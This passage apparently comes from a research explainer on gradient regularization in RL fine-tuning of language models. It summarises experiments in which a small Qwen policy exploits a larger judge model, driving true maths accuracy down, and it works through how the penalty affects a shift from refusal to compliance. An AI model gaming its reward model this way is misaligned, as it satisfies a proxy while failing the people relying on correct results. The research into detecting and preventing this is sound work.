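The reasoning is that penalizing the gradient favors flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the reward. Under suitable assumptions, similar outputs near a flat maximum also get similar scores. If the true reward is always close for similar outputs, a proxy that scores them very differently must be wrong about some of them, so avoiding steep regions should keep the proxy more accurate. The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas a language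 model's tokens are discrete. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that the proof doesn't rule out regions where the proxy is flat but wrong.

In one experiment, a small Qwen model was trained on school mathematics using scores from a larger judge model. As the policy began to exploit the judge, the gradient grew and true accuracy collapsed. Regularizing the gradient prevented this. The paper reports that gradient regularization outperformed a KL penalty across its experiments, including a higher GPT-judged win rate in RLHF and less overemphasis on answer format in mathematics.

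They also found that periodically replacing the reference model with the latest policy, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, leads to flatter regions where the reward model is more accurate. This helps with reward errors but doesn't help preserve the original model's behavior.

The simplest model, with one logit for each group of outputs, suggests that this penalty would strongly discourage the power-law policy that produces rewards averaging 1.5 million once in 100,000 outputs. The gradient on those outputs' logit is about 15. If complying has probability $q$ and earns $\Delta$ more reward than refusing, the gradient is $q(1-q)\Delta$. It peaks at $0.25\Delta$ when the decision is evenly split and falls to about $0.01\Delta$ when compliance reaches 99%. The gradient is therefore almost as small after a completed reversal as it was under the original refusal, so the penalty hardly pushes the policy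 back toward refusing.
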